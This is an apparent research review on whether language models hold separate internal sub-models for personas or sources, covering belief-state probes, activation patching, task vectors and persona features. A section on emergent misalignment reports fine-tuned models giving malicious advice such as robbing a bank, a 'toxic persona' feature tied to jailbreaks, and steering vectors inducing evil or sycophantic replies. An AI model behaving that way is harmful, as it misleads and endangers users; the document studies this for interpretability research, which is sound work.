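The belief state now has six entries and takes the form (w·a, (1 − w)·b). Here w is the probability that the document comes from A, a is the belief about A's hidden state on the assumption that A is the source, and b is the equivalent for B. After token x it becomes

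(w·a A(x), (1 − w)·b B(x)) / total

where the total is the sum of the six entries before division. Each block passes through its own matrix as if the other source didn't exist, and only the division links them. Written out like this, ideal prediction looks like two sub-models with a weighting step, as in the machine with two coin models.

The equation does not specify how a network computes the six numbers. The network has separate sub-models only if each block has its own update machinery, so that damaging A's part would leave predictions on B's documents intact.

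A network may not need to store a source's matrix in its weights. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer that could update a belief vector using statistics about pairs and triples of tokens in its context, without forming the full update matrix. In principle, one such set of weights could work for many sources, because the context would supply what differs between them. The construction proves only that a transformer can update beliefs this way, and training might produce a different method.

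In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) ran the experiment closest to the required test. They trained a four-layer transformer on an equal mixture of two Mess3 processes. Both processes use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals the source. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the six-entry belief state with an R² of about 0.985. The R² for an untrained network was about 0.45, well above zero because even random weights preserve some information about the tokens.

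As evidence for one source builds up, the other source's block shrinks towards zero, which the equation requires. The network's activations also spread over fewer dimensions when the source is clear. This counts against the idea that every possible speaker stays fully active throughout a text.

But a regression only shows what information the activations contain, not whether one mechanism or two put it there. Either would give the same R². Ray and colleagues leave open what different sources share inside a network. Their two sources also make sharing easy, because both follow the same formula with different values for two parameters. Sharing would be harder in a mixture of two unrelated processes.

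Some of the tools for the missing test already exist. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how attention carries out belief updates in enough detail to predict a network's attention pattern and the vectors its heads move. Someone could apply this analysis to a mixture, then damage one source's update and measure the effect on the other. For a test closer to language, *SimpleStories persona model* (desh2806) provides a five-million-parameter model fine-tuned on an equal mixture of stories from five known personas, but no analysis of its internals.

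If a network only counts outcomes, as Laplace's rule does, its internal structure need not reflect the number of sources. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from N coins with evenly spaced biases. The transformers' losses closely followed those of an ideal predictor, even rising at first when the test sequence came from a fair coin, because the first few flips made a biased coin look likely. These losses measure outputs, so they don't show that the networks count.

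### Matching a network to an ideal predictor

Another approach compares a whole network with the ideal Bayesian calculation. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) did this for LSTMs on 14 tasks whose best strategies can be computed exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next outcome of a variable with unknown probabilities. In the other four, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents.

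The researchers compared the internal states of the LSTM and the ideal agent using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be matched to a state of the first, so that matched states give the same outputs and, on the same input, lead to matched states. Since the match can only be approximate for a neural network, they trained a small network to translate the ideal agent's states into the LSTM's, and another to translate back. On most tasks, the translated states were close to the real ones.

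Often, though, the states of untrained LSTMs matched just as well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because a random recurrent network's state still depends on its past inputs, so a flexible translator can extract the relevant information. The translated states also gave outputs close to the correct ones, which is more convincing evidence.

Even a perfect match would not show how many sub-models there are. If the machine with two coin models rescaled its scores to sum to 1 after every toss, each pair of scores would correspond to exactly one value of the counter. The two machines would then simulate each other perfectly, so they would be computationally equivalent by this definition, although only one of them has separate parts to edit.

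### Rival strategies that share a layer

Tracing a circuit gives more direct evidence. One of the best-understood circuits in transformers contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Riechers and colleagues illustrate its use with two invented sources, one that always writes about Mr. Dursley and one that always writes about Mr. Wonka. Once either name has appeared, an induction head can supply it after the next "Mr." The head needs no separate parts for Dursley and Wonka, because it copies the name from the context. The researchers trained transformers on this mixture and saw the kind of bump in the loss curve that usually accompanies the formation of induction heads.

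Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a circuit shared by strategies that actually compete. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters followed by a third for it to label. The third character always matched one of the first two. The data included 12,800 kinds of character, and each kind kept the same label throughout training.

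The network could therefore solve the task in two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, or it could remember from training which label belonged to the character and look for that label in the sequence. To see which strategy determined the network's answer, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test sequences, so that copying and memory would give different answers.

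The copying strategy dominated early in training. The memory strategy gradually replaced it over a long period when both were present. Both strategies used almost the same second layer, where heads pick out a label and copy it to the output, even though the shift looks from the outside like a contest between two systems. The strategies differed in the first layer, where heads attended to the previous token under the copying strategy and to the current token under the memory strategy.

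The researchers confirmed this by swapping weights between different stages of training. A network with the final version of the second layer behaved like the original at nearly every stage, including when copying was dominant. When they froze the first layer instead, the network's behaviour stopped changing. They also found that the copying strategy appeared early partly because the slower memory strategy helped build the second layer that both needed. A one-layer network can learn the memory strategy by itself, so the task did not force this sharing.

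The result shows that two behaviours can compete for the same output while relying on much of the same machinery. It is less clear how far this extends to personas, because both strategies solve one task and normally give the same answer, whereas two kinds of writer often give different ones. Also, one strategy took over from the other across millions of training sequences, not within a single text.

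### Why training may favour sharing

Personas differ along many dimensions, so giving each one its own sub-model would be inefficient. Suppose writers vary in ten two-valued traits, such as young or old, formal or casual, and cheerful or gloomy. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If a network divided a billion parameters evenly among 1,024 sub-models, each would have fewer than a million parameters and would have to learn spelling and grammar separately, from about a thousandth of the text on average. A shared mechanism could learn grammar once, from all the text, and adjust the result for the ten traits.

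Even in superposition, the small networks' combined parameters have to fit within those of the large network. *Circuits in Superposition 2* finds that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of independent small networks it can run grows only with the square of its width. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that language models get around this limit by sharing mechanisms. For example, the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France could both use one general mechanism for producing the word "Paris".

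Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested part of the argument. They ran five independent processes side by side, each with three-dimensional hidden states, and merged the five outputs at every step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data marked a token as a combination of five symbols. Tracking every joint possibility would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. For the ten two-valued traits, the same formulas give 1,023 dimensions and 10.

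Eleven dimensions held 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, while the joint scheme would have needed 135. Each process had its own two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, nearly at right angles to the others. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint scheme, gave similar results, so the saving came from a bias in training rather than a shortage of dimensions.

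With real traits, however, evidence about one is often evidence about another. A misspelling could come from a child or from an adult in a hurry, so learning that the writer is an adult makes haste more likely. Tracking each trait separately loses this information. The researchers imitated this by replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes all five clues in a token unreliable together. At every noise level, the network still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when noise was low, but slowly added dimensions to capture the links between processes when noise was high.

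The neat layout of activations in these measurements doesn't prove that one set of weights serves every combination, but it is evidence against a separate region for each persona. If a network trained on human writing worked the same way, its specialised parts might correspond to traits such as age or formality, and a persona would be a combination of traits.

### When specialised parts should win

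Sharing is useful only when the sources have something in common. The images in Havasi and colleagues' experiment were unrelated, and the network split almost completely into separate subnetworks. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a standard network didn't have enough capacity for two independent subnetworks, so the researchers made the two training images identical some of the time, which let the subnetworks share features. Accuracy varied from roughly 74% to 77% depending on how often the images matched. In a network with twice as many filters, it varied only between about 78% and 79%, so sharing mattered less when the network had more capacity.

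Specialised parts should also do better when different sources require the same features to be used in incompatible ways, or when traits interact so strongly that each combination needs its own rules. They are more practical for a source that is common enough in the training data to justify its own parameters. They also interfere with one another less if only a few are active at once, which is usually the case for text because most passages have one writer.

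By these standards, a language model would benefit more from separate parts for Finnish text and Python code than from separate parts for a cheerful and a gloomy writer of English. Finnish and Python have different vocabularies and grammars, and they rarely appear in the same document. The two English writers share nearly all their words and rules, so a separate part for each would mostly duplicate the other. Even Finnish and Python have some things in common, such as arithmetic and matching brackets. A trained network could reasonably handle those in shared layers and keep specialised parts for the spelling and syntax that differ.

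## Activation patching experiments in language models

Nobody has a list of the sources behind a large language model's training text, so researchers cannot compare the model's internals with those sources. But they can change an internal state while the model runs and measure the effect on its output, as the engineer did with the coin machines.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run. It takes four steps:

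1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its internal states.
2. Start a second run on a target prompt that differs from the source in a known way.
3. At a chosen layer and token position, overwrite the target run's state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unpatched target run.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the overwriting step as

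h_i^(j)(T) = h_i′^(j)(S)

where h is the residual stream after layer j, S and T are the source and target prompts, and i′ and i are token positions in them. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the saved state contained information that the later layers use. The regressions on belief states could show only that a network's activations contained certain information.

A patch can cover the whole residual stream at one position, or just the output of an MLP layer, an attention layer or a single head. The choice of position also matters. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer. This avoids having to align prompts of different lengths, but in the later layers the state at that position may already contain the finished answer, in which case copying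 it transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

Patches also need controls, because almost any large change to a network's states will affect its output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches in states saved from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, to measure how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens. The other patches the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the suspected circuit. The real patch counts as evidence for the circuit only if its effect is larger than that of both controls.

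### A two-step test

A hypothetical model that can write as someone living in 1900 or in 2020 illustrates what patching can show about sub-models. A researcher asks each persona which country has Tehran as its capital, and which has Bangkok.

| Writer | Tehran | Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Persia | Siam |
| 2020 | Iran | Thailand |

All four answers differ, so each one identifies both the writer and the question. In both steps, the source run uses the 1900 writer and the Tehran question. The target run uses the 2020 writer and the Bangkok question, and its unpatched answer is "Thailand".

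The first step is a persona patch, in which the researcher copies the state that encodes the writer from the source run into the target run. If the model then answers "Siam", the patch has changed the writer but not the question. If it answers "Persia", the patch has transferred the whole answer from the source run.

An answer of "Siam" would rule out a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair of writer and question, but it would be consistent with all three hypotheses. A shared conditioned mechanism would produce the older name from the new estimate of the writer. Gated modules would route the question to the module for 1900. Even fully separate sub-models would produce "Siam" if the patch covered the numbers that weight each sub-model, just as overwriting the running estimate had the same effect on both coin machines.

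The second step is a result patch. The model might first identify the country in the question and then choose a name for it. The researcher copies the state that represents the country from the run with the 1900 writer into the run with the 2020 writer. If the two runs share a mechanism, the answer should be "Iran", which combines the source run's country with the target run's writer. If the sub-models are separate, the answer should still be "Thailand", because the copied state belongs to the 1900 sub-model, which has almost no influence in the 2020 run.

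| Hypothesis | Persona patch | Result patch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sub-models | Siam, if the patch covers the numbers that weight the sub-models | Thailand |
| Shared conditioned mechanism | Siam | Iran |
| Gated modules | Siam | Iran if the shared trunk identifies the country; Thailand or a muddled answer if a module does |

The result patch can distinguish the hypotheses only within a certain range of layers. Patching too early has the same effect as replacing "Bangkok" with "Tehran" in the prompt, so every hypothesis predicts "Iran". If the patch comes too late, the state already holds the word "Persia", so every hypothesis predicts "Persia".

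If the sub-models all run at once, the 2020 sub-model would also have worked out in the source run that Tehran is the capital of Iran, even though its answer had almost no weight. Copying the entire residual stream would carry that result over too, and the model would answer "Iran" despite having separate sub-models. The researcher should therefore first patch between the two questions under the 1900 writer alone, to find which states the 1900 answers depend on, and then copy only those states across writers. If the first patch doesn't turn "Siam" into "Persia", the researcher has missed the relevant state, and an answer of "Thailand" in the main experiment would not be evidence of separate sub-models.

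If the patched run output "Iran" in a well-controlled experiment, that would mean the computation for the 2020 writer can use a result from the 1900 run. Different weights might still choose the name for each writer afterwards. Repeating the patch at later and later layers would help locate where sharing stops, if it does.

### A persona patch in a small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) carried out the equivalent of a persona patch in a two-layer transformer whose main circuits they had traced. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. The network had to predict the next state with no label identifying the chain in use.

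With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised the tables and used the context to identify the right one. The first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), and the second attention layer averaged these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

The final MLP layer then combined φ with the current state s_n to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues patched φ from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the network made its predictions from B's table.

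This circuit has the form g(c, ẑ), with φ as the estimate of the source. One MLP layer served every chain, which is striking because the researchers had drawn the tables independently and the chains had little to share. Different groups of neurons within that layer might still store different tables, though. The patch changes which table the network uses but doesn't show how the layer stores them, so the layer could still contain smaller gated modules.

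### Prompts that mix several tasks

In a large language model, the closest thing to φ is a task vector, an internal state that encodes which task the prompt's examples demonstrate. Like a persona, a task is a latent variable, and it is convenient to study because researchers can control the evidence for each task by choosing the examples.

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained 80 sums in random order, 20 answered in digits and 20 each in English, French and Spanish words. It ended with "91 + 83" unanswered. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. The researchers tried four sets of tasks on this model, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B, all now several generations old. In every set, each model gave substantial median probability to the answers of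 at least two tasks.

The probabilities often differed from each task's share of the examples. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or writing the country in capital letters. None of the models gave much probability to the last letter of a word, although it was the answer in half of that prompt's examples. Within the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models generally ranked more of the correct answers near the top.

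Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model of 86 million parameters from scratch. Each task was to output the character at a fixed position in an eight-character string. During training, every prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed second-character and sixth-character examples. The model split its probability between the two answers roughly in proportion to the examples, giving each about half when the examples were evenly divided.

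GPT-2's gradual response looks more like an average over the examples than the behavior of an ideal Bayesian predictor that expects a single task per prompt. If such a predictor allowed a 1% chance of error in each example, and 11 of 20 examples came from one task and nine from the other, it would put odds of at least 9,800 to 1 on the task with 11. GPT-2's training had not determined how to handle a mixed prompt, so the averaging must come from the way the network happened to solve the single-task prompts.

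#### A construction with parallel heads

Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer with K heads in each attention layer could respond to mixed prompts by running K tasks separately but at the same time. For each example in the prompt, the network computes each task's answer and compares it with the answer given, treating a difference near zero as a match. It then weights each task's answer to the final query by the share of examples that match that task.

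This is a set of sub-models with a weighting step, much like the machine with two coin models. In a model that writes text, the weighting step would also need to average probabilities rather than logits. The researchers chose the weights by hand, and they point out that training would not necessarily produce them.

Training does sometimes produce separate heads in a simpler setting. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies attention trained to solve several regression problems in parallel, where each problem depends on its own part of the input. Each problem got its own head when there were enough, but with fewer heads, some served more than one problem. In a model with three heads and two problems, all three heads contributed to both, and one had a positive effect on one answer and a negative effect on the other. Heads were shared even though problems with no input in common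 are the most favourable case for separate parts.

#### Averaging two task vectors

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B. For each task, they ran 100 prompts with 60 examples each and averaged the states at the final "=" or similar token. They then patched the average into runs that contained a query but no examples, and chose the layer where this gave the most correct answers. The best layer was 14 for copying and adding numbers, and 19 for translating them.

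Mixed prompts produced task vectors that lay between those of the single tasks. Prompts with an even mixture of three tasks gave vectors near the middle of the triangle formed by the three single-task vectors, at least in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks as well as possible.

The causal test was to patch in a weighted average of two task vectors,

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

with λ between 0 and 1. A single patched vector was enough to make the model spread its probability over both tasks' answers. The match with real mixed prompts was imperfect. Irrelevant outputs received more probability, particularly in translation, though the two correct answers usually still ranked first and second. The probabilities also responded less evenly to changes in λ. The researchers conclude that averaging task vectors can produce the effect but does not fully explain it.

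For the question of sub-models, this experiment is a persona patch with intermediate settings. A single vector at one position can make the later layers split their probability between two tasks. Those layers might apply one computation to an intermediate input, or they might contain two modules that the vector partly activates. A result patch could help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

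After the first token of an answer, the models tended to settle on one task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. Any good predictor of a mixture would do the same, because once the answer to 91 + 83 has begun in French, the Spanish answer no longer fits the text. The collapse therefore need not mean that one of several competing agents has won. Across a series of fresh queries, a model that kept matching the share of examples and added its own answers to the prompt would behave like a Pólya urn, and would not settle on one task. Starting from 20 examples of each of two tasks, the long-run share of either task would fall between about 35% and 65% in roughly 95% of runs.

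### Later work on task vectors

The averaging seems to start with the individual examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied function vectors, a type of task vector that sums the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token. They computed a separate vector for each example by letting these heads read only that example. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the full prompt, with an average R² of at least 0.875. Adding the weighted sum to a prompt without examples recovered most of the full-prompt vector's effect on accuracy.

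The weights depend on how ambiguous each example is, not only on its position. When some examples fitted two tasks and others only one, the heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, and this preference was stronger when the examples could exchange information. Wang and colleagues used prompts that demonstrate one task, but the same arithmetic would give a prompt with two tasks a vector between those of the individual tasks, as in Llama-3 8B. A shared route that adds up evidence from examples explains this more simply than a separate evidence counter for each task.

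Other results point to partly specialised components. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose outputs, when translated into vocabulary words, describe the task. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, such a head might produce "cities", while different heads retrieve the answer, "Tokyo". Scaling up the task heads' outputs made more of the retrieval heads find the right answer, so choosing the task and carrying it out are partly separate processes in the network.

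On average, 73% of the task heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. A head's output could also change with the task. One head produced "cities" for questions about capitals and "companies" for questions about manufacturers. Patching the task heads recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism.

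The same experiments include something close to competition between tasks. A prompt listed "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended task was to name the producer, Dodge, but the North Korean missile example fits both "producer" and "country". The model answered "America". Compared with unambiguous prompts, such prompts activated the task heads for "producer" more weakly and those for "country" more strongly. Yang and colleagues describe this as a competing circuit that dilutes the signal for the intended task. The evidence is exploratory, and the two signals could be feeding the same retrieval heads. Still, two internal representations push the model towards different answers at the same time, which one could not have established from the output probabilities alone.

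Specialised parts of a model need not match the components of a mixture, however. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds that function vectors from instructions and from examples rely on different model components, even for the same task. The task therefore has two partly separate routes into the network, and counting mixture components in the output would not reveal them.

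Nor does every task fit into one vector. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that the examples in a prompt change each attention head's output according to an exact formula:

u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not read the examples, w is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and b is what it reads from them. If 40% of the head's attention falls on the examples, w is 0.6. A fixed task vector is only added, like b, whereas w rescales u′, which depends on the query.

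The researchers averaged w and b over prompts for a task and applied them at every layer to prompts without examples. Across eight tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this generally worked better than fixed vectors, which had failed on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. A few layers and positions mattered most, and these differed between tasks. A persona that affects how a model reasons, as well as which words it chooses, may be just as hard to capture with a single patch. If a persona patch fails, the researcher may have copied too little, so the failure would be weak evidence for separate sub-models.

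### Personas that differ by one word

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied patching directly to personas. They gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark under 16 personas, each telling the model that it was a certain kind of student, such as a good, dumb, Asian or Black student. The persona prompts differed in only one token.

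The personas had very small effects on the answers. Negative descriptions such as "dumb" lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 compared with positive ones. Replacing "good" with "bad" made 272 correct answers wrong and 245 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 27 correct answers, or about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The patterns for racial and colour-based descriptions were too inconsistent for any firm conclusion.

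Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas for patching and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other, which left 71 to 300 questions per pair. They then copied the outputs of individual layers from the correct run into the incorrect one. MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 did most to restore the correct answer in all ten pairs.

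The researchers propose that the early MLP layers turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then read. Two further results support this. Patching the first MLP layer at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. Patching the early MLP layers also changed what later heads attended to. Several heads attended more to words for racial identities, and this attention fell sharply when the MLP states came from a persona such as "good student". Llama 3.2 3B gave similar layer-level results, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B had some additional important layers that the researchers could not explain.

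Part of the early-layer result follows from the design. The two prompts differ in only one word, so at the start of the run all the information about the persona is at that word's position. Patching there is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The heads that respond to several racial identities are more informative because they suggest that specialised parts may correspond to a type of trait and serve many personas. That finding comes from inspecting attention patterns by hand on a small sample of questions.

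The overlap in layers is consistent with a shared mechanism, but one layer contains thousands of neurons, so separate sub-models could occupy the same layers. Both runs in each pair also use the same question, so a middle-layer patch that restores the correct answer could be transferring the persona, an intermediate result or part of the answer. The study of implicit personalization also keeps the question fixed, as does *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025), which patches between helpful and unhelpful role descriptions while a model judges whether a document is relevant. None of the three studies combines each of two personas with each of two questions.

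### Patching concepts and languages separately

A translation experiment comes closest to the full two-step test. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing five examples of translated words, followed by a new word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the source task was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target task was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Here the output language corresponds to the persona and the concept to the question.

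The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "Book" in Italian |

In the early layers, the patch had no effect on the answer. In the later layers, it changed both the language and the concept. In the layers between, it changed only the language, which is the equivalent of "Siam". So at that position the model determines the output language before the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite.

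They then patched the position of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through to the last, replacing the target run's states for "lemon" with states from a German-to-Italian translation of "book". The model output the Chinese word for "book". This worked when the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, which is about where information about the concept stops passing from that position to the last token. As in the "Iran" case, a run translating between one pair of languages used an intermediate result from a run translating between another pair.

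To test how far the concept depends on language, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several source prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and whose output languages also varied. If a model translates with a separate circuit for each pair of languages, such an average should be a confusing mixture. If each state is the sum of a common concept part and a language part, averaging keeps the concept:

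(1/k) Σ z_i = z_concept + (1/k) Σ z_language,i

Patching in the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from a single source prompt did. Averaging over different example words with the languages held fixed did not raise the probability, so the improvement came from combining languages. Results were similar in six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 2B. Models could also write a definition of the concept from the averaged state.

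These results are strong evidence against a complete sub-model for each pair of languages. They are compatible with separate parts at the end of the process, and the researchers' preferred explanation includes a decoding circuit for each output language. A shared concept followed by language-specific decoding would be a case of gated modules. Later work on multilingual circuits examines the boundary between the shared and language-specific parts in more detail.

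These experiments used simple concepts such as "book" and "lemon", which mean much the same in every language. Personas can disagree about facts as well as words. The writers from 1900 and 2020 mean the same country by "Persia" and "Iran", so the model could use a shared state for the country. But they would give different numbers for Jupiter's known moons (five in 1900, about 79 in 2020), so the model might have to use its estimate of the writer much earlier in its computation.

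## Evidence from features and persona directions

Researchers who patch an internal state copy thousands of numbers at once, usually without knowing what any of them represent. Other researchers look within the state for features, which are directions that represent properties such as sarcasm or childishness. If a model keeps an estimate of who is speaking, that estimate could consist of such features.

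### Finding and using a persona direction

A single entry in a residual-stream vector rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the whole vector x as a combination of learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. The set of features can be very large (2.1 million in an experiment on GPT-4o), but training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately with nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is strongest and name the feature based on their best guess at what it represents.

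Persona vectors are simpler to compute. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of research by Chen and colleagues, describes prompts that make a model display a trait, such as evil, and prompts that make it do the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of responses. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, use the same method and write the vector for layer l as

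v_l = ā_l(Y⁺) − ā_l(Y⁻)

where Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the responses with and without the trait, and ā_l is the mean residual-stream activation over their tokens. To steer a model, researchers add αv_l to the residual stream while the model writes. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

Chen and colleagues added persona vectors to the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The evil vector was also active before an evil response began, so it reflected something the model had already computed from the prompt.

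This kind of steering is a persona patch with adjustable strength. Like any persona patch, it would change the voice whichever of the three hypotheses is true.

Averaging can also make a trait look more uniform than it is. Suppose turning on a trait changes two entries of the state by (2, 2) for half the questions and by (2, −2) for the other half. The average change is (2, 0), which doesn't match the actual change for any question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences agree in direction with their average. A vector that steers well across many topics is therefore some evidence that the model represents the trait consistently, but the parts of the model that use the vector could still be separate.

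### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona feature

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

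The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's middle layer to find out what had changed inside it. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features that had grown stronger. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models with the same features in reverse reduced misalignment.

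The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comic villain. The increase in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

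Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad advice in the training data more probable. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how a weight change can do this. Some fine-tuning methods can learn to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, and if that vector points along a persona direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

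The toxic persona feature could be a switch that activates a complete villain sub-model, but the other nine features make this less likely. Several of them relate to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did. Different training sets also strengthened different mixtures of features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. The "evil" persona therefore looks more like a combination of traits than one self-contained part, although each trait could still have its own machinery downstream. Wang and colleagues say that learning how these features interact may require studying circuits.

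Misalignment was also quick to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 training steps on correct code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So little training probably changed which existing behaviour the model used rather than rebuilding the mechanisms that produce it. The reversal was incomplete, however, since the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code.

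How researchers choose features affects these results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses Wang and colleagues' method, then selects features by hand, prioritizing those whose descriptions mention things like uncensored personas, harmful content or mockery. This can find persona features that matter, but it can't show how much of the change in the model is unrelated to personas.

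### Why the layer matters

Beckmann and Butlin cite work, including Soligo and colleagues (2025), in which steering was most effective in a narrow band of middle layers and did almost nothing in late layers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a similar band for a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with this direction worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, with the largest effect at layer 23. The direction was easiest to read from the activations at layer 32, where steering with it had little effect on the model's choice.

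The band is evidence against the idea that a model first computes a neutral answer and adds a persona's style at the very end, because steering in late layers should then work well. Separate sub-models are still compatible with the band, because under all three hypotheses the network has to determine who is speaking before its later layers can use that information.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, where they find that personas diverge mainly in the final third of the layers, but they measured something different. They gave three models short statements that a certain kind of person, such as a liberal, a utilitarian or an extravert, would or would not make, and compared the activations at each statement's last token. The models read the statements but did not have to answer as anyone. For statements about agreeableness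 in Llama 3 8B, the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate, rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last. These comparisons show where the difference is easiest to see, which need not be where it affects the output.

Cintas and colleagues also looked for the entries of the last-layer vector that best identified each persona. The five ethical outlooks shared 719 of the 4,096 entries (17.6%), and each had between 15 and 57 unique to it. The four political outlooks shared 386, and each had between 84 and 227 unique to it. These counts are weak evidence about whether the personas have separate sub-models, because separate sub-models can write to the same entries, just as separate small networks can use the same neurons, and one mechanism can write different values to different entries for different personas. The study included no interventions that could distinguish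 these cases.

### A few dimensions for 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped a much larger set of characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. After removing responses that were not in character, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the rest. They kept separate averages for responses in which the model fully took on the character and those in which it still called itself an AI.

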